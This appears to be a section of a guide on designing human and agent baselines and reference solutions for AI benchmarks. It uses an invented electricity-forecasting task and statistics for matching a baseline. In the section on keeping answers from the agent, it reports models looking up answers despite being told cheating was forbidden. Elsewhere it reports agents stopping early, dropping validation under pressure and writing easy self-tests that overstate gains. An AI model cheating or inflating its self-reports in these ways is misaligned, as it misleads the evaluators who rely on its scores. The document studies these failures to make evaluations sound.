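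**Attempts and incentives.** *TasteVal* compares the best human attempt on each task with a model's average over six runs. This puts the models at a disadvantage, because a model that performs exactly like a typical expert will fall short of the best expert. Incentives also need more care when people can use AI. Someone paid a fixed fee per finished task can submit the agent's first answer, which makes the result an agent-only baseline instead of a human-AI one. A bonus tied to the held-out score gives people a reason to check the agent's work.

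### Selected tasks and unequal limits

Even a carefully specified baseline can mislead if evaluators choose tasks that favour one side. The clearest example is *CentaurEval* (Luo, Ni and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for measuring what people contribute to AI-assisted programming. The researchers recruited 45 current students and recent graduates in computing subjects who regularly used coding agents. Each participant did two tasks without AI and two with GitHub Copilot, a programming assistant, with 60 minutes per task. The researchers varied the task order and used each problem in both conditions, so that practice effects or an unusually hard problem would be unlikely to favour either condition.

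| Condition | Share of tasks solved | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 0.67% | 0.23% to 1.94% |
| Model alone, with a researcher fixing procedural failures | 2.89% | 1.70% to 4.88% |
| People alone | 18.89% | 12.1% to 28.2% |
| People with AI | 31.11% | 22.5% to 41.3% |

With 45 people and two tasks each, the last two percentages correspond to 17 and 28 solved tasks out of 90. The intervals overlap, but each participant worked in both conditions, and the difference is significant in a paired test ($p = 0.007$). The benefit was largest on the hardest third, where people solved 2 of 30 tasks alone and 7 of 30 with AI. On the easiest third, they solved 11 alone and 13 with AI.

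The near-zero score for the model alone mostly reflects how Luo, Ni and colleagues selected the tasks. They kept a task template only if a widely used model solved at most 5% of its variants and each of several leading models solved at most 10%. They also added tedious components to make manual work inefficient, which helps explain why AI improved on the people's unassisted results. *CentaurEval* therefore shows that people and AI did better together on some tasks than either did alone, but not how common such tasks are. To estimate that, evaluators would have to sample tasks from ordinary work before seeing how any model does on them.

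The results also reflect the models that Copilot's agent mode supported in July 2025, and the researchers say some tasks may stop needing a person as agents improve. Anyone who wants to apply the 0.67% to a current model should rerun the benchmark. The choice of participants matters too, because students who still take exams without AI may be better at unassisted work than professionals who stopped working without AI two years ago.

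The *AgentDS* competition has a similar selection effect. Luo, Du and colleagues built its 17 data science problems from artificial data designed so that standard methods would do poorly and industry knowledge would help. Teams could submit up to 100 answers per problem over their ten days, while the three coding tools that ran without human help had ten minutes for each. The tools would have placed 9th, 10th and 11th among the 29 teams, with overall scores of 0.510, 0.458 and 0.382, compared with 0.860 for the best team.

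All three tools ran Claude Opus 4.7, which was newer than any model the teams could have used in October 2025. So the agents had a better model, while the teams had far more time and many more attempts. Finding out which advantage was larger would require giving the agents ten days or giving the teams the newer model.

Ranks in the middle of the table are also a poor measure of skill, because a team scored zero on any problem it skipped. If every team had entered every problem, the average score would have been just over 0.5, but the median team scored 0.156, so many teams must have skipped a lot of problems. An agent that submits something for all 17 can pass those teams just by entering more problems. Even GPT-4o, a much older model that was asked only once for a program on each problem, would have placed 14th. For a baseline, the gap to the best team is more informative than the agents'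 rank.

### The same model on both sides

The comparison between people and the agent in *AppSci-Bench* looks better balanced, because both used Claude Opus 4.8. The people worked in Claude Code, and the agent ran in Srivastava and colleagues' own harness. Nobody attempted a task they had written. The table orders the two human attempts at each task by score and gives the agent's average over three builds.

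| What the system has to do | Lower human score | Higher human score | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review supplier invoices | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.72 |
| Summarize customer calls | 0.45 | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| Find policy violations in documents | 0.43 | 0.66 | 0.35 |
| Make slides | 0.43 | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Serve airline customers | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.61 |
| Answer questions about sales records | 0.51 | 0.70 | 0.65 |
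| Serve bank customers | 0.09 | 0.21 | 0.09 |
| Unweighted mean | 0.49 | 0.66 | 0.54 |

Averaged over both attempts, the people score 0.58, about 0.04 more than the agent. That lead comes entirely from the invoice task, since both sides average 0.51 on the other six tasks. The agent's three invoice builds had a spread of 0.38 around their mean, so at least one must have done very badly while another did well. A few more builds could have changed the overall result.

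Which of the two human attempts serves as the baseline matters more than the difference between people and agent. The agent would lose by 0.12 if evaluators kept the better attempt on each task, as *TasteVal* does, but win by about 0.04 if they kept the worse one. With two people per task, evaluators can't tell whether the gap between the two people reflects skill, luck or how they used Claude Code.

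The researchers averaged only successful agent builds but counted both human attempts regardless of outcome. Excluding failures can raise an agent's average considerably. If three builds score 0.64 and a fourth produces nothing, the average is 0.64 without the failure and 0.48 with it. The exclusion probably mattered less here, because all 42 builds that Opus 4.8 made in this harness produced something the researchers could score. A company that wants to leave an agent unattended would still need to include failures in the average.

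Despite its label, the "human baseline" comparison comes closest to measuring what a person adds to Opus 4.8, but it doesn't isolate that contribution because the human attempts also used a different harness, Claude Code. Opus 4.8 used about three times as many tokens per build in Claude Code as in the researchers' harness and scored higher on average, so part of any human advantage could come from Claude Code. The researchers also ran Opus 4.8 alone in Claude Code for another part of the study. Comparing those builds with the human attempts would have come much closer to isolating the person's contribution.

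The study suggests that people may have contributed by questioning the simulated customer more thoroughly. They obtained 83% of the relevant requirements, compared with 59% for Opus 4.8, and typically asked for clarification more than 20 times. They also kept asking questions while they worked, whereas the agent tended to ask first and then build. But better questioning didn't guarantee a better system. Both people on the slides task obtained 88% of the requirements and still scored below the agent.

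### Whether people and AI beat the better of the two

In experiments from before the current generation of coding agents, people with an AI tool sometimes did worse than the tool alone, even though they could always have accepted its answer. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023 and measured effects with Hedges' $g$, the difference between two average scores in standard deviations.

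People with AI did better than people alone ($g = 0.64$), but worse than either people or the AI alone, whichever was better ($g = -0.23$, interval -0.39 to -0.07). Combining the two helped when people were better than the AI ($g = 0.46$) and worsened results when the AI was better ($g = -0.54$).

Two experiments in the review show how this can happen. In detecting fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73% of the time, people alone 55%, and people who saw the AI's answer 69%, because they overruled it too often when it was right. In classifying birds, the AI was also right 73% of the time, but people were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with its help. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

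This evidence applies only loosely to programming with an agent. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) points out that the experiments predate frontier language models and mostly concern classification systems. In over 95% of the combined systems, the AI gave an input and a person made the final decision. An engineer who directs a coding agent for two days can also split up the work, run tests and change the plan. The review found a positive average effect for tasks that involve creating something ($g = 0.19$), but the estimate rests on 34 effect sizes and its interval runs from -0.09 to 0.48.

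The experiments may also have given people too little chance to learn. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* reanalysed the review's studies and found that most didn't tell participants whether they had been right. There was tentative evidence that the combination did better in studies with feedback. AI explanations were associated with gains when people also got feedback and with losses when they didn't. The studies differed in other ways, so feedback may not have caused these differences, but the results are still a reason to let baseliners practise with the agent on similar tasks and see their scores before the real attempt.

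Later results are mixed on whether people working with AI do better than either alone. *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026) used three stock-ordering problems to compare people, a language model, and people who saw the model's recommendation. All three also had the output of a conventional planning algorithm. People with the language model scored 0.534 on average, compared with 0.484 for the better of the other two, a gain of about 10%. Khosravi and Huo reanalysed six clinical settings and found that in all of them doctors with AI did better than doctors alone but worse than the AI alone. Their one positive case was *CentaurEval*, whose tasks were chosen to need both a person and an AI.

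A human-AI baseline can therefore be lower than an agent-only baseline on the same task, and evaluators won't know unless they run the agent alone as well. The number of tasks they need depends on the closer of the two comparisons. For 5% error rates on each comparison and a probability of at least $1-\beta$ of detecting both gains, Khosravi and Huo show that roughly this many tasks are enough:

$$n \ge (z_{0.95} + z_{1-\beta/2})^2 \, \max_{j \in \{H,A\}} \frac{\sigma_j^2}{(\Delta_j - \delta_j)^2}$$

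The $z$ values come from the normal distribution, $\sigma_j$ measures how much the gain varies between tasks, and $\delta_j$ is the improvement the company requires. Suppose the utility tests its engineers on many regional grids and the gains match the earlier invented example, 0.05 over the person and 0.03 over the model, each with a standard deviation of 0.1. If the utility requires no minimum improvement and wants an 80% chance of detecting both gains, it needs about 35 grids to show that the pair beats the person and about 96 to show that the pair also beats the model.

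Testing the person, the agent and the pair on all 96 grids would be very expensive. Khosravi and Huo propose running the pair on every task and repeating only some tasks with the person or the agent alone. Under their rule, evaluators repeat a task more often when its outcome is hard to predict or the comparison is close, and less often when repeating it is expensive. The frequency is inversely proportional to the square root of the cost. If an expert attempt costs 32 times as much as a model run, as in *TasteVal*, evaluators would repeat about 5.7 tasks with the agent alone for each one they repeat with the person alone, all else being equal.

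The method needs a small pilot in which people, the agent, and human-agent pairs attempt the same tasks. It can do worse than a simpler rule when the two comparisons are about equally hard. Khosravi and Huo have so far tested it only on synthetic and partly synthetic data. An evaluator without the budget for any of this can still give the agent the same tasks, tools and limits as the people, and publish its score beside theirs.

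## Building the reference solution with coding agents

After choosing the people, tools and limits, evaluators need a program whose score can serve as the baseline. Coding agents make it practical to build several versions using different methods and keep the best one. But a program can look better than it is because the agent found the answers or wrote itself easy tests, or because the program happened to do well on the data used to choose the best version. The steps below guard against these errors, with examples from the invented electricity task.

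| Step | What the human does | What goes wrong | How it shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Write the task and scorer | Defines the output and the measure, then tries the scorer on a perfect answer and a worthless one | The scorer rewards bad work | A flat forecast gets a respectable score |
| 2. Seal the held-out test | Gives the fifth year to a colleague who takes no part in building | The agent finds the data | One build scores far above the rest, or its log contains a download |
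| 3. Brief the agent | Lists the requirements, the limits and the conditions for stopping | The agent guesses or stops early | Most of the budget is left over |
| 4. Survey published methods | Reads the papers the agent found and picks several methods | The agent misdescribes a method | The paper doesn't match the summary |
| 5. Run several independent builds | Starts each build in a clean workspace with the same budget | A build gets stuck | The same error returns after several repairs |
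| 6. Select on validation data | Compares the builds on days that none of them used | Luck picks the winner | A different build wins on other weeks |
| 7. Review the code | Has an expert read the winning program | The program relies on facts it won't have in practice | The score drops when the expert removes them |
| 8. Score once | Has the colleague run the program on the fifth year | The team sees the score and goes back to revise | The log lists several held-out runs |
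| 9. Freeze and record | Stores the program, its software, the instructions, the logs and the costs | Nobody can repeat the result | The stored program gives a different score |

### Testing the scorer

Evaluators can have agents write the tests as well as the program, if they check those tests. *ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2026) gave models a working program and its documentation and asked them to write a new program that behaves the same way. Its 200 tasks have almost 250,000 tests, which a coding agent running Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote by trying many inputs on the original programs and recording what they did.

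Yang and colleagues kept a test only if the original program passed it every time and a dummy program that did nothing useful failed it. A test that the original fails is wrong or unstable, and one that the dummy passes is worthless, perhaps because it only checks that the program ended without an error. An automatic checker also flagged weak tests, such as those that look for a very short piece of text, and the agent rewrote them. The dummy passed 18.5% of tests on average without the checker and 3.7% with it. The researchers then deleted the tests it still passed.

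These checks only rule out the extremes. A program that handles common inputs correctly and rare ones badly can still pass most tests. Yang and colleagues therefore measured line coverage, the share of the original program's code that the tests run. Across 100 projects, the agent's tests covered 79.7% on average and the developers' own tests 56.8%. But many of the developers' tests targeted small parts of the code. On 12 projects whose developers had written tests for the whole program's behaviour, the agent's tests covered 62% and the developers' 66%. A test can also run a line of code without detecting a mistake in it, and none of these tests measure speed or memory use.

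Duplicate tests also distort a score, because a behaviour with ten tests counts ten times as much as a behaviour with one. For Vetto's *ProgramBench Vetted*, a set of 50 similar tasks, five models write tests in up to 15 runs per program, and a later stage removes the duplicates. Human reviewers step in when automatic repairs keep failing. Vetto's claim that the results are fairer needs independent confirmation because Vetto is describing its own product, but removing duplicates makes sense whoever wrote the tests.

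The forecasting scorer needs only a few checks of this kind. The real demand figures should score exactly 1, and a flat line should score close to 0. The rule that copies last week's demand should score 0.56, as it did before. The real figures shifted by one hour should score much lower than 1, because otherwise a program that confuses summer and winter time could still score well.

### Keeping the answers away from the agent

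Telling an agent not to look up the answer does not reliably stop it from doing so. In *ProgramBench*, models normally work without the internet and can run the original program but not read its file. When Yang and colleagues gave four models internet access and told them that cheating was forbidden, a panel of nine language-model judges flagged cheating on 36% of tasks for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 21% for Claude Opus 4.6, 20% for Gemini 3 Flash and 1% for GPT 5 mini. Most of the flagged runs had looked up the program's source code. The judges disagreed on 40% to 57% of tasks for the three stronger models, so reviewing logs afterwards is an unreliable substitute for blocking access.

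Someone building a reference solution has a harder problem, because the agent needs the web to find published methods. Grid operators often publish past demand, so an agent that searches for forecasting papers could also download the fifth year's records. To prevent this, the utility can have one agent search the literature online and a person read what it found and save the useful papers. The building agents then work offline with only those papers and the four years of records.

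### Briefing the agent and choosing methods

Besides describing the program, the brief should tell the agent how much time to spend and what to try when its first version works, because agents often stop well before their limits. In 98.1% of the 1,800 main *ProgramBench* runs, the agent submitted its program voluntarily, although no program passed every test for its task. GPT 5.4 used a median of 17 commands per task. The agents couldn't see the final tests, so they may have believed they had finished. If an agent stops early when building a baseline, the program is weaker and sets an easier target.

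Agents also miss explicit instructions. In the harness that Srivastava and colleagues built for *AppSci-Bench*, one agent plans the work and passes written instructions to another that writes the code. In about 10% of builds, the exact names of the input and output fields were lost between the two agents. Such requirements belong in a file that every agent reads, with an automatic check for each. The person giving the brief should also avoid pressing for shortcuts. When a simulated customer in the same benchmark pushed agents to drop validation, they did so in every case the researchers could measure.

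Relying on a single method chosen by the agent is risky. Yang and colleagues tested models that had to write in a different programming language from the original program. Scores fell for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 but rose by 4.2% for all three GPT models, which suggests that the GPT models had not been choosing the language that suited them best. The experiment tested languages rather than forecasting methods, but the remedy for both is to assign some of the choices. The utility's engineer could assign a regression on weather and calendar data to one build, a method that combines many decision trees to another, and a neural network to a third, and let the agent choose the method for two more.

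### How much builds differ

Two attempts by the same model with the same instructions can differ enormously. In *Can Vibe Coding Beat Graduate CS Students?*, Danassis (2025) ran a tournament between programs written by people and programs written by language models. Each program runs a delivery company with two vehicles and bids against one rival for 50 deliveries, one at a time. The lower bid wins each delivery, and each program then plans routes for the deliveries it won. The company with the higher profit wins the match.

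Of the 17 human programs, 12 came from a 2020 postgraduate course at EPFL, a Swiss university, where students had two to three weeks to write them. Staff at an EPFL laboratory wrote the other five as simple baselines. GPT-5 Thinking, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4.1 and DeepSeek R1 each wrote ten of the 40 model-written programs, two for each of five prompting methods. The 57 programs played 38,304 matches on simplified road maps of four countries.

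Student programs took the first five places, and the best one won 97% of its matches. The best model-written program, by GPT-5, came sixth with 85%. Of the 40 model-written programs, 33 finished below a baseline that bids the same estimated average cost for every delivery.

The comparison was uneven. The student programs were the top eight from a class tournament plus four others that did well against the simple baselines, while the model-written programs only had to run without known bugs. But the models got repeated chances to fix their bugs, whereas nobody fixed the students' programs, and a student program that crashed lost the match. The models also date from 2025, before Claude Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, and people fed them their error messages by hand. The ranking is therefore weak evidence of what a current coding agent would achieve.

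The differences between paired attempts are more useful to someone planning a build. With one prompt, R1 wrote a program that won an average of 79 of its 112 matches per tournament and another that won 13. With a different prompt, GPT-5's two programs won 95 and 59. An evaluator who asked R1 for a single program could have got a decent baseline or a useless one without knowing which.

Some builds never worked. Programs exceeded time limits or failed to deliver parcels they had won, and models other than GPT-5 often couldn't fix a bug after 5 to 15 rounds of error messages. The only remedy Danassis found was to start again, and it took substantially more than 40 programs to get 40 that worked. Whoever runs the builds should decide in advance how many failed repairs end an attempt, and should record the abandoned attempts. Otherwise, readers will think the method is more reliable than it is.

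Later versions can also be worse than earlier ones. When GPT-5 Pro tried to improve the winning student program, the result won 90 matches per tournament instead of 108 and dropped to tenth place. In another test, GPT-5 suggested improvements to programs by all four models, and each model then applied them to its own code. Average wins across each model's two programs fell for all four models, and Gemini's fell from 66 to 8. The exact sizes of these drops mean little with only two programs per model, but the evaluator should keep every working version and switch to a new one only when it does better on validation data.

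### Choosing the winner without fooling yourself

Suppose the utility runs five builds and compares them on validation data, which are days from the first four years that it withheld from every build. Each build has a true quality of 0.60, meaning it would average 0.60 over an unlimited supply of new days. Because the validation set is limited, the measured scores scatter around 0.60 with a standard deviation of 0.05. The utility picks the build with the highest measured score.

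If the errors are independent and follow a normal distribution, the expected score of the apparent winner among $n$ builds is:

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{best apparent score}] = \mu + c_n\,\sigma$$

Here $\mu$ is the true quality, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the validation error, and $c_n$ is the expected largest value among $n$ draws from a standard normal distribution. For five builds, $c_5$ is about 1.16, so the winner's expected score is $0.60 + 1.16 \times 0.05$, or about 0.66. The error grows with the number of builds:

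| Number of builds | Expected best apparent score | True quality of the winner |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| 5 | 0.66 | 0.60 |
| 10 | 0.68 | 0.60 |
| 20 | 0.69 | 0.60 |

If the utility publishes 0.66 as its baseline, a model whose program has a true quality of 0.63 will probably appear to fall short, even though the program is better than all five builds. A fresh test removes this bias because its error is as likely to lower the score as to raise it.

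Choosing among builds is still worthwhile when some really are better. Let true quality vary between builds with a standard deviation $\tau$. The winner's apparent and true scores are then, on average:

$$\text{apparent} = \mu + c_n\sqrt{\tau^2 + \sigma^2}, \qquad \text{true} = \mu + c_n\,\frac{\tau^2}{\sqrt{\tau^2 + \sigma^2}}$$

When $\tau$ and $\sigma$ are both 0.05, the winner of five builds has a validation score of 0.68 but a true score of 0.64. Its true score is 0.04 higher than that of a build picked at random, and its validation score overstates its quality by 0.04.

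The errors won't be fully independent, because all the builds are scored on the same validation days. An unusually mild winter may make every forecast look good without changing which build wins. If three quarters of the error variance is shared, the overstatement from choosing among five equally good builds falls from about 0.06 to 0.03. The shared error remains in the winner's validation score, which is another reason to use a fresh year for the final test.

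The utility can check how much the choice of winner depends on luck by redrawing the validation weeks at random, with repeats allowed, and picking the winner again each time. If one build wins 95 of 100 redraws, its lead is probably real. If the wins are spread across three builds, the utility may as well choose the simplest of them.

### Tests that the builder writes for itself

Everything so far assumes that a person provides the validation data. In *AppSci-Bench*, Srivastava and colleagues instead told agents to write their own tests, score their program on them, and keep improving it until the score stopped rising or the budget ran out. In 86 of 132 builds (65%), the agent nearly reached the maximum score on its own tests, after an average of 2.5 rounds of testing. In 26 builds, the first score was already at least 0.99, so the tests gave the agent nothing to improve. Held-out scores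 were much lower. The agents' test sets had a median of only 7.5 examples, which may partly explain why they were so easy.

The researchers then examined 24 attempted improvements in 13 builds by Claude Opus 4.8. They left out eight builds that immediately reached the maximum score on their own tests, so the sample excludes some of the least useful tests. In 11 of the attempts, both the agent's own score and the held-out score changed, and they moved in the same direction 10 times. In six others, the agent's own score rose but the held-out score didn't move, so the agent accepted a change with no measurable benefit. In the remaining seven, the agent's own score fell or stayed the same.

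In these attempts, scores rose by an average of 16.9 points on the agent's own tests and 3.2 points on the held-out test. In the one attempt on the invoice task, the score on the agent's own tests rose by 54.9 points, while the held-out score did not change. Tests that an agent writes itself are therefore fairly good at showing whether a change helps, but very bad at showing how much it helps.

Srivastava and colleagues also detected no benefit from telling agents to improve their work this way, though the uncertainty is large. For Opus 4.8 in the researchers' own harness, the estimated effect was -2.7 points, with an interval from -15.7 to +10.4. The utility should let its agents write tests to find bugs, but a person should write the validation set and keep its answers out of the agents' workspace.

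### What an expert can find in the code

Some mistakes don't stop a program from running or getting a plausible score. Before the tournament, Danassis asked the four models to plan deliveries with A*, a standard method for finding the cheapest route. A* guarantees the cheapest route only if its estimate of the remaining cost is never too high. The instructions stated this rule repeatedly, yet three of the four models broke it in their first program. One program by Claude followed the rule at first but broke it after Danassis asked Claude to fix the program's bugs. The faulty programs' plans still delivered every parcel, so a test that checked only for valid plans would have passed them.

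The electricity task allows a mistake that is even harder to notice. The records contain the actual temperature for every hour, so a program could use tomorrow's temperature to predict tomorrow's demand, but engineers on the real grid have only a weather forecast. The program would do very well on the validation data and on the fifth year, because both contain actual temperatures, and then do worse on the real grid. An expert who reads the code would see where the temperatures come from. Running the program again with archived weather forecasts would show how much of its score depended on the mistake.

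Agent-written programs are often short enough to read in full. Among *ProgramBench* solutions that passed at least 75% of their tests, the median length was 1,173 lines, compared with 3,068 for the original programs. But models tend to put most of their code in a few files with long functions, which makes each part harder to check separately. The expert should trace where the data come from, look for hard-coded answers, and confirm that the program uses the intended method. After any correction, the program should be run on the validation data again before anyone opens the held-out test.

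### The final score and the record

The colleague who holds the fifth year now runs the program on it once. If the team changes the method because the score is disappointing, the fifth year has become validation data and they need another year for the final test. The same applies if they score all five builds on the fifth year and publish the highest score, because that brings back the selection error. The team can reasonably fix a crash, such as one caused by a leap day, as long as they leave the method unchanged and record the fix.

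Afterwards, nobody edits the program. The team stores it with the exact versions of the software it needs, so others can rerun it even if the model that wrote it is no longer available. The team should also keep the instructions, the papers, the agents' logs, the hours and money spent, every abandoned build, and the losing builds' validation scores. If a stronger agent appears later, the utility can use it to build a new reference solution, but the old program and its score should stay unchanged.

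### Three ways to divide the work

These steps don't specify how much an expert intervenes while the agent builds the solution. The expert can direct the agent throughout, give it a published method to implement, or let it work alone after briefing it.

| | Expert directs the agent | Agent implements a published method | Agent works alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human's part during the build | Chooses the approach, questions results, changes course | Chooses the paper and checks the code against it | None |
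| Kind of baseline | Human-AI | Human-AI, with less direction | Agent-only |
| What the score represents | Skilled work with current tools | A known method in competent hands | What the agent achieves without expert help |
| Main weakness | Depends heavily on the expert | The code may depart from the paper | The agent may pick a poor method or stop early |
| How the weakness shows | A second expert gets a very different score | The program can't reproduce the paper's results | A simple rule does about as well |

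If the utility wants to know whether a new model can replace engineers who use today's tools, it needs an expert-directed baseline, the most expensive choice, because that is how its engineers work. It should have at least two experts direct separate builds, because in *AppSci-Bench*, where people worked with Claude Code, two people's scores on the same task often differed widely.

Giving the agent a published method takes less expert time and makes the result less dependent on one person's judgement. But the agent can implement even a well-known method incorrectly. In preliminary tests by Danassis, all four models correctly implemented value iteration, a textbook method for making a series of decisions, on their first try, but most then got the A* search algorithm wrong. When they had to plan routes for several vehicles using local search, another standard method, the profits ranged from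 19% above those of a simple teaching program to 194% below. An evaluator should therefore first run the new program on the paper's own data. If it can't come close to the published result there, its score on the electricity task doesn't show how well the published method would do.

An agent working alone costs the least, but relying on one for the only reference solution to a large project is risky. *ProgramBench* tested agents working entirely alone, with one agent per task and a six-hour limit. The best model, Claude Opus 4.7, passed at least 95% of the tests on only 3% of tasks. Longer runs or newer models may do better.

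None of these studies had the same experts and agents try all three arrangements on one task, so an evaluator can't assume that expert direction produces the best program, especially given the earlier experiments in which people with AI did worse than the AI alone.

### How two system cards document their references

Anthropic's biological risk assessments show that readers may need to know a lot about a reference solution. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 and its later card for Claude Opus 5 both report two evaluations it ran with Dyno Therapeutics, a biotechnology company, but neither card documents a reference solution built with a coding agent.

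In the RNA evaluation, participants receive RNA sequences with measured scores. They predict the scores of other sequences and propose new ones that should score highly. The reference is the performance of 57 people Dyno has tested since 2018. Anthropic describes them as coming from the leading edge of the US job market for machine learning in biology. They were told to spend no more than two to three hours. Each model made eight attempts, each with two hours of tool use, a GPU and a million tokens. Dyno graded people and models by the same rubric.

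The cards don't state whether the human participants could use AI tools. Someone who took the test in 2018 had no coding agent, but more recent participants may have had one, so some of the 57 results may be AI-assisted. To find out, we would need the dates of the attempts and the rules on AI use.

In the second evaluation, models predict which of 1,000 variants of a virus shell will assemble correctly. The virus is harmless, and gene therapies use its shell for delivery. The evaluation has no human baseline. Its reference solution is a simple application of ESM-2, an existing AI model for proteins, and is compared mainly with models that have neither ESM-2 nor training data. Although ESM-2 is AI, applying it simply is very different from having a coding agent build the best predictor it can. Anthropic also ran models with access to ESM-2, and those runs could have provided an agent-only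 baseline for later models.

Both evaluations handle the final test well. They use unpublished data, and in the virus-shell evaluation each model could submit its predictions to Dyno's system only once. An outside company that holds the answers can enforce a single-submission limit better than the team building the solution can.

For the RNA evaluation, Anthropic set two thresholds in advance. To pass the lower one, a model's average had to beat the 75th percentile of the human participants, and to pass the higher one, it had to beat the best participant. Sonnet 5 beat the 90th percentile on prediction but did not pass the lower threshold on design. Opus 5 passed the lower threshold on both. Both models also beat the ESM-2 reference in the virus-shell evaluation.

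Anthropic concludes that Opus 5 matches top performers in the US job market on this kind of task, but beating the 75th percentile doesn't by itself support such a strong claim. The card adds that an Opus 5 attempt beat the best human at predicting the scores of the top sequences, but this was only one of eight attempts, and Anthropic had set no threshold for that measure. Anthropic also reports the highest score among several versions of each model, which raises the figures slightly, just as the best of five equal builds looks better than it is. Reporting the highest score is a reasonable precaution in a risk assessment, because overstating a dangerous ability is safer than missing it.

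Anthropic treats both evaluations as early indicators, with passing them "necessary but not sufficient" for the ability to design new biological sequences or predict their properties. A model that fails them probably lacks the ability, while one that passes may still lack other skills that real projects need. Anthropic judged that Opus 5, despite its results, had not reached the company's threshold for helping to create novel biological weapons, partly because other evidence showed that Claude Mythos 5, an earlier model, was stronger in this field.

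Another RNA test resembles how a team might build a reference solution from earlier work. Anthropic gave each model eight graded reports from attempts by Claude Mythos Preview and 24 hours of tool use, and asked it to do better. Sonnet 5 improved on every measure. Anthropic doesn't compare these results with the human scores, because the participants never saw such reports. Dyno could get a human-AI baseline by giving a new group of specialists the same reports, 24 hours and a named coding agent, then grading their work on the unpublished data.

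## Scoring a model against the baseline

Evaluators who have a baseline still need a rule for deciding whether a model matched or exceeded it. Suppose six engineers each build the electricity forecaster once by directing a coding agent, and their programs score 0.50, 0.58, 0.60, 0.64, 0.67 and 0.73 on the held-out year. The mean is 0.62 and the standard deviation is 0.08. The model then does the task alone ten times, and its programs average 0.68, with a standard deviation of 0.06. (These invented scores replace the earlier ones.) The model's mean is 0.06 higher than the engineers', but one engineer scored above it, and six other engineers might have produced a different mean.

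### Normalized scores

Many benchmarks report a normalized score, which divides the model's improvement over a starting point by the reference's improvement over the same point, as Jaffe and Sherburn's scale does. An earlier example is RE-Bench (2024), METR's set of seven machine learning research tasks, which put 0 at the starting solution and 1 at a reference solution. *OWE-Bench* (Cole, Dimakis and colleagues, 2026) cites RE-Bench as a precedent for scoring its 26 long engineering tasks.

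The formula puts tasks with different units on one scale, but it exaggerates small differences when the reference is close to the start. If the utility's start is the rule that copies last week's demand, which scores 0.56, the model's normalized score is 0.12/0.06, or 2, even though its programs forecast only 6 more hours in every 100 correctly than the reference does. *AgentHPOBench* (2026), a benchmark in which agents tune the settings of machine learning programs, limits each score to between -1 and 1 for this reason. *OWE-Bench* limits scores to between 0 and 1. Either range turns the model's 2 into a 1, so a limited score can't show that a model exceeded its reference.

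Other papers calculate a "normalized score" differently. *Budget-Aware LLM Discovery via Cost-Calibrated Frontier Utility* (2026) divides the result by the reference without subtracting the starting score, which here gives 0.68/0.62, or 1.1. The utility could therefore publish a normalized score of 1.0, 1.1 or 2.0 for the same programs, so readers need the raw scores too.

Readers also need to know what the top of the scale represents. In *OWE-Bench*, it is an exact answer for six tasks and an estimated engineering limit for another six. For the other 14, it is based on best-known results with a margin added, models or reference solutions, or targets chosen by the task authors. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest average, 54.6%, but Cole and colleagues warn against reading such figures as percentages of human capability.

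### Testing for a match

To decide whether the model matched the engineers, the utility should go back to the raw scores and put a confidence interval around the difference between the means:

$$(\bar{x}_M - \bar{x}_B) \pm t\,\sqrt{\frac{s_M^2}{n_M} + \frac{s_B^2}{n_B}}$$

Here $\bar{x}$ is the mean, $s$ the standard deviation and $n$ the number of scores for the model ($M$) and the baseline ($B$). The multiplier $t$ depends on the confidence level and is larger for small samples. For a 95% interval, Welch's method, which allows the two groups to vary by different amounts, gives a $t$ of about 2.29. The square root is 0.038, so the interval is 0.06 ± 0.086, or about -0.03 to 0.15.

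A model exceeds the baseline if the whole interval lies above zero. This one doesn't, so the lead of 0.06 could be luck.

Matching requires a margin, the largest shortfall that still counts as a match. Drug regulators have long used such a rule to test whether a new treatment is acceptably close to an established one, and they call it non-inferiority. The European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on the Choice of the Non-Inferiority Margin* (2005) recommends fixing the margin before the trial and then checking the lower end of the 95% interval:

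$$\text{lower limit of } (\bar{x}_M - \bar{x}_B) > -\text{margin}$$

If the utility chose a margin of 0.05 in advance, the model matches the baseline, because -0.03 is above -0.05. The data don't show that it exceeds the baseline. According to the guideline, the term "non-inferiority" is misleading if taken literally, because a treatment can pass even if it is slightly worse.

Machine learning researchers have adopted the same rule. *Suitability Filter* (2025) uses a one-sided Welch's test to check whether a classifier is still accurate enough on new data. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) explains that a one-sided test at the 0.025 level gives the same result as the 95% interval.

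With a margin of 0.05, the possible results look like this:

| 95% interval for model minus baseline | Verdict |
|---|---|
| 0.01 to 0.11 | Exceeds the baseline |
| -0.03 to 0.15 | Matches it, and may or may not exceed it |
| -0.04 to -0.01 | Matches it, although the model is probably slightly worse |
| -0.11 to 0.23 | Too uncertain to call |
| -0.15 to -0.06 | Falls short |

If the utility had three builds and three model runs with the same means and standard deviations, the interval would be -0.11 to 0.23. This interval includes zero, so the difference isn't statistically significant, but it also includes shortfalls of twice the margin. If evaluators treated "no significant difference" as a match, collecting less data could make it easier for a model to pass.

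### How large the margin should be

The margin should depend on the consequences of a worse result. With a margin of 0.05, the utility accepts up to 438 more hours a year, out of 8,760, in which the forecast misses by over 2%. If those extra misses would cost more than the model saves, the margin is too wide. The European Medicines Agency doesn't accept a small study as a reason to widen the margin, because the size of the study doesn't change how harmful a difference is.

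The agency also advises against setting the margin as a share of the established drug's advantage over a placebo. A pass mark of 0.9 on a normalized scale sets the margin in a similar way, by allowing a shortfall of one tenth of the gap between the starting and reference scores. In the utility's case, the allowed shortfall is 0.006, or about 53 hours a year. On a grid where the copying rule scored 0.10 and the engineers 0.90, it would be about 700 hours a year, although a bad forecast might be just as expensive there.

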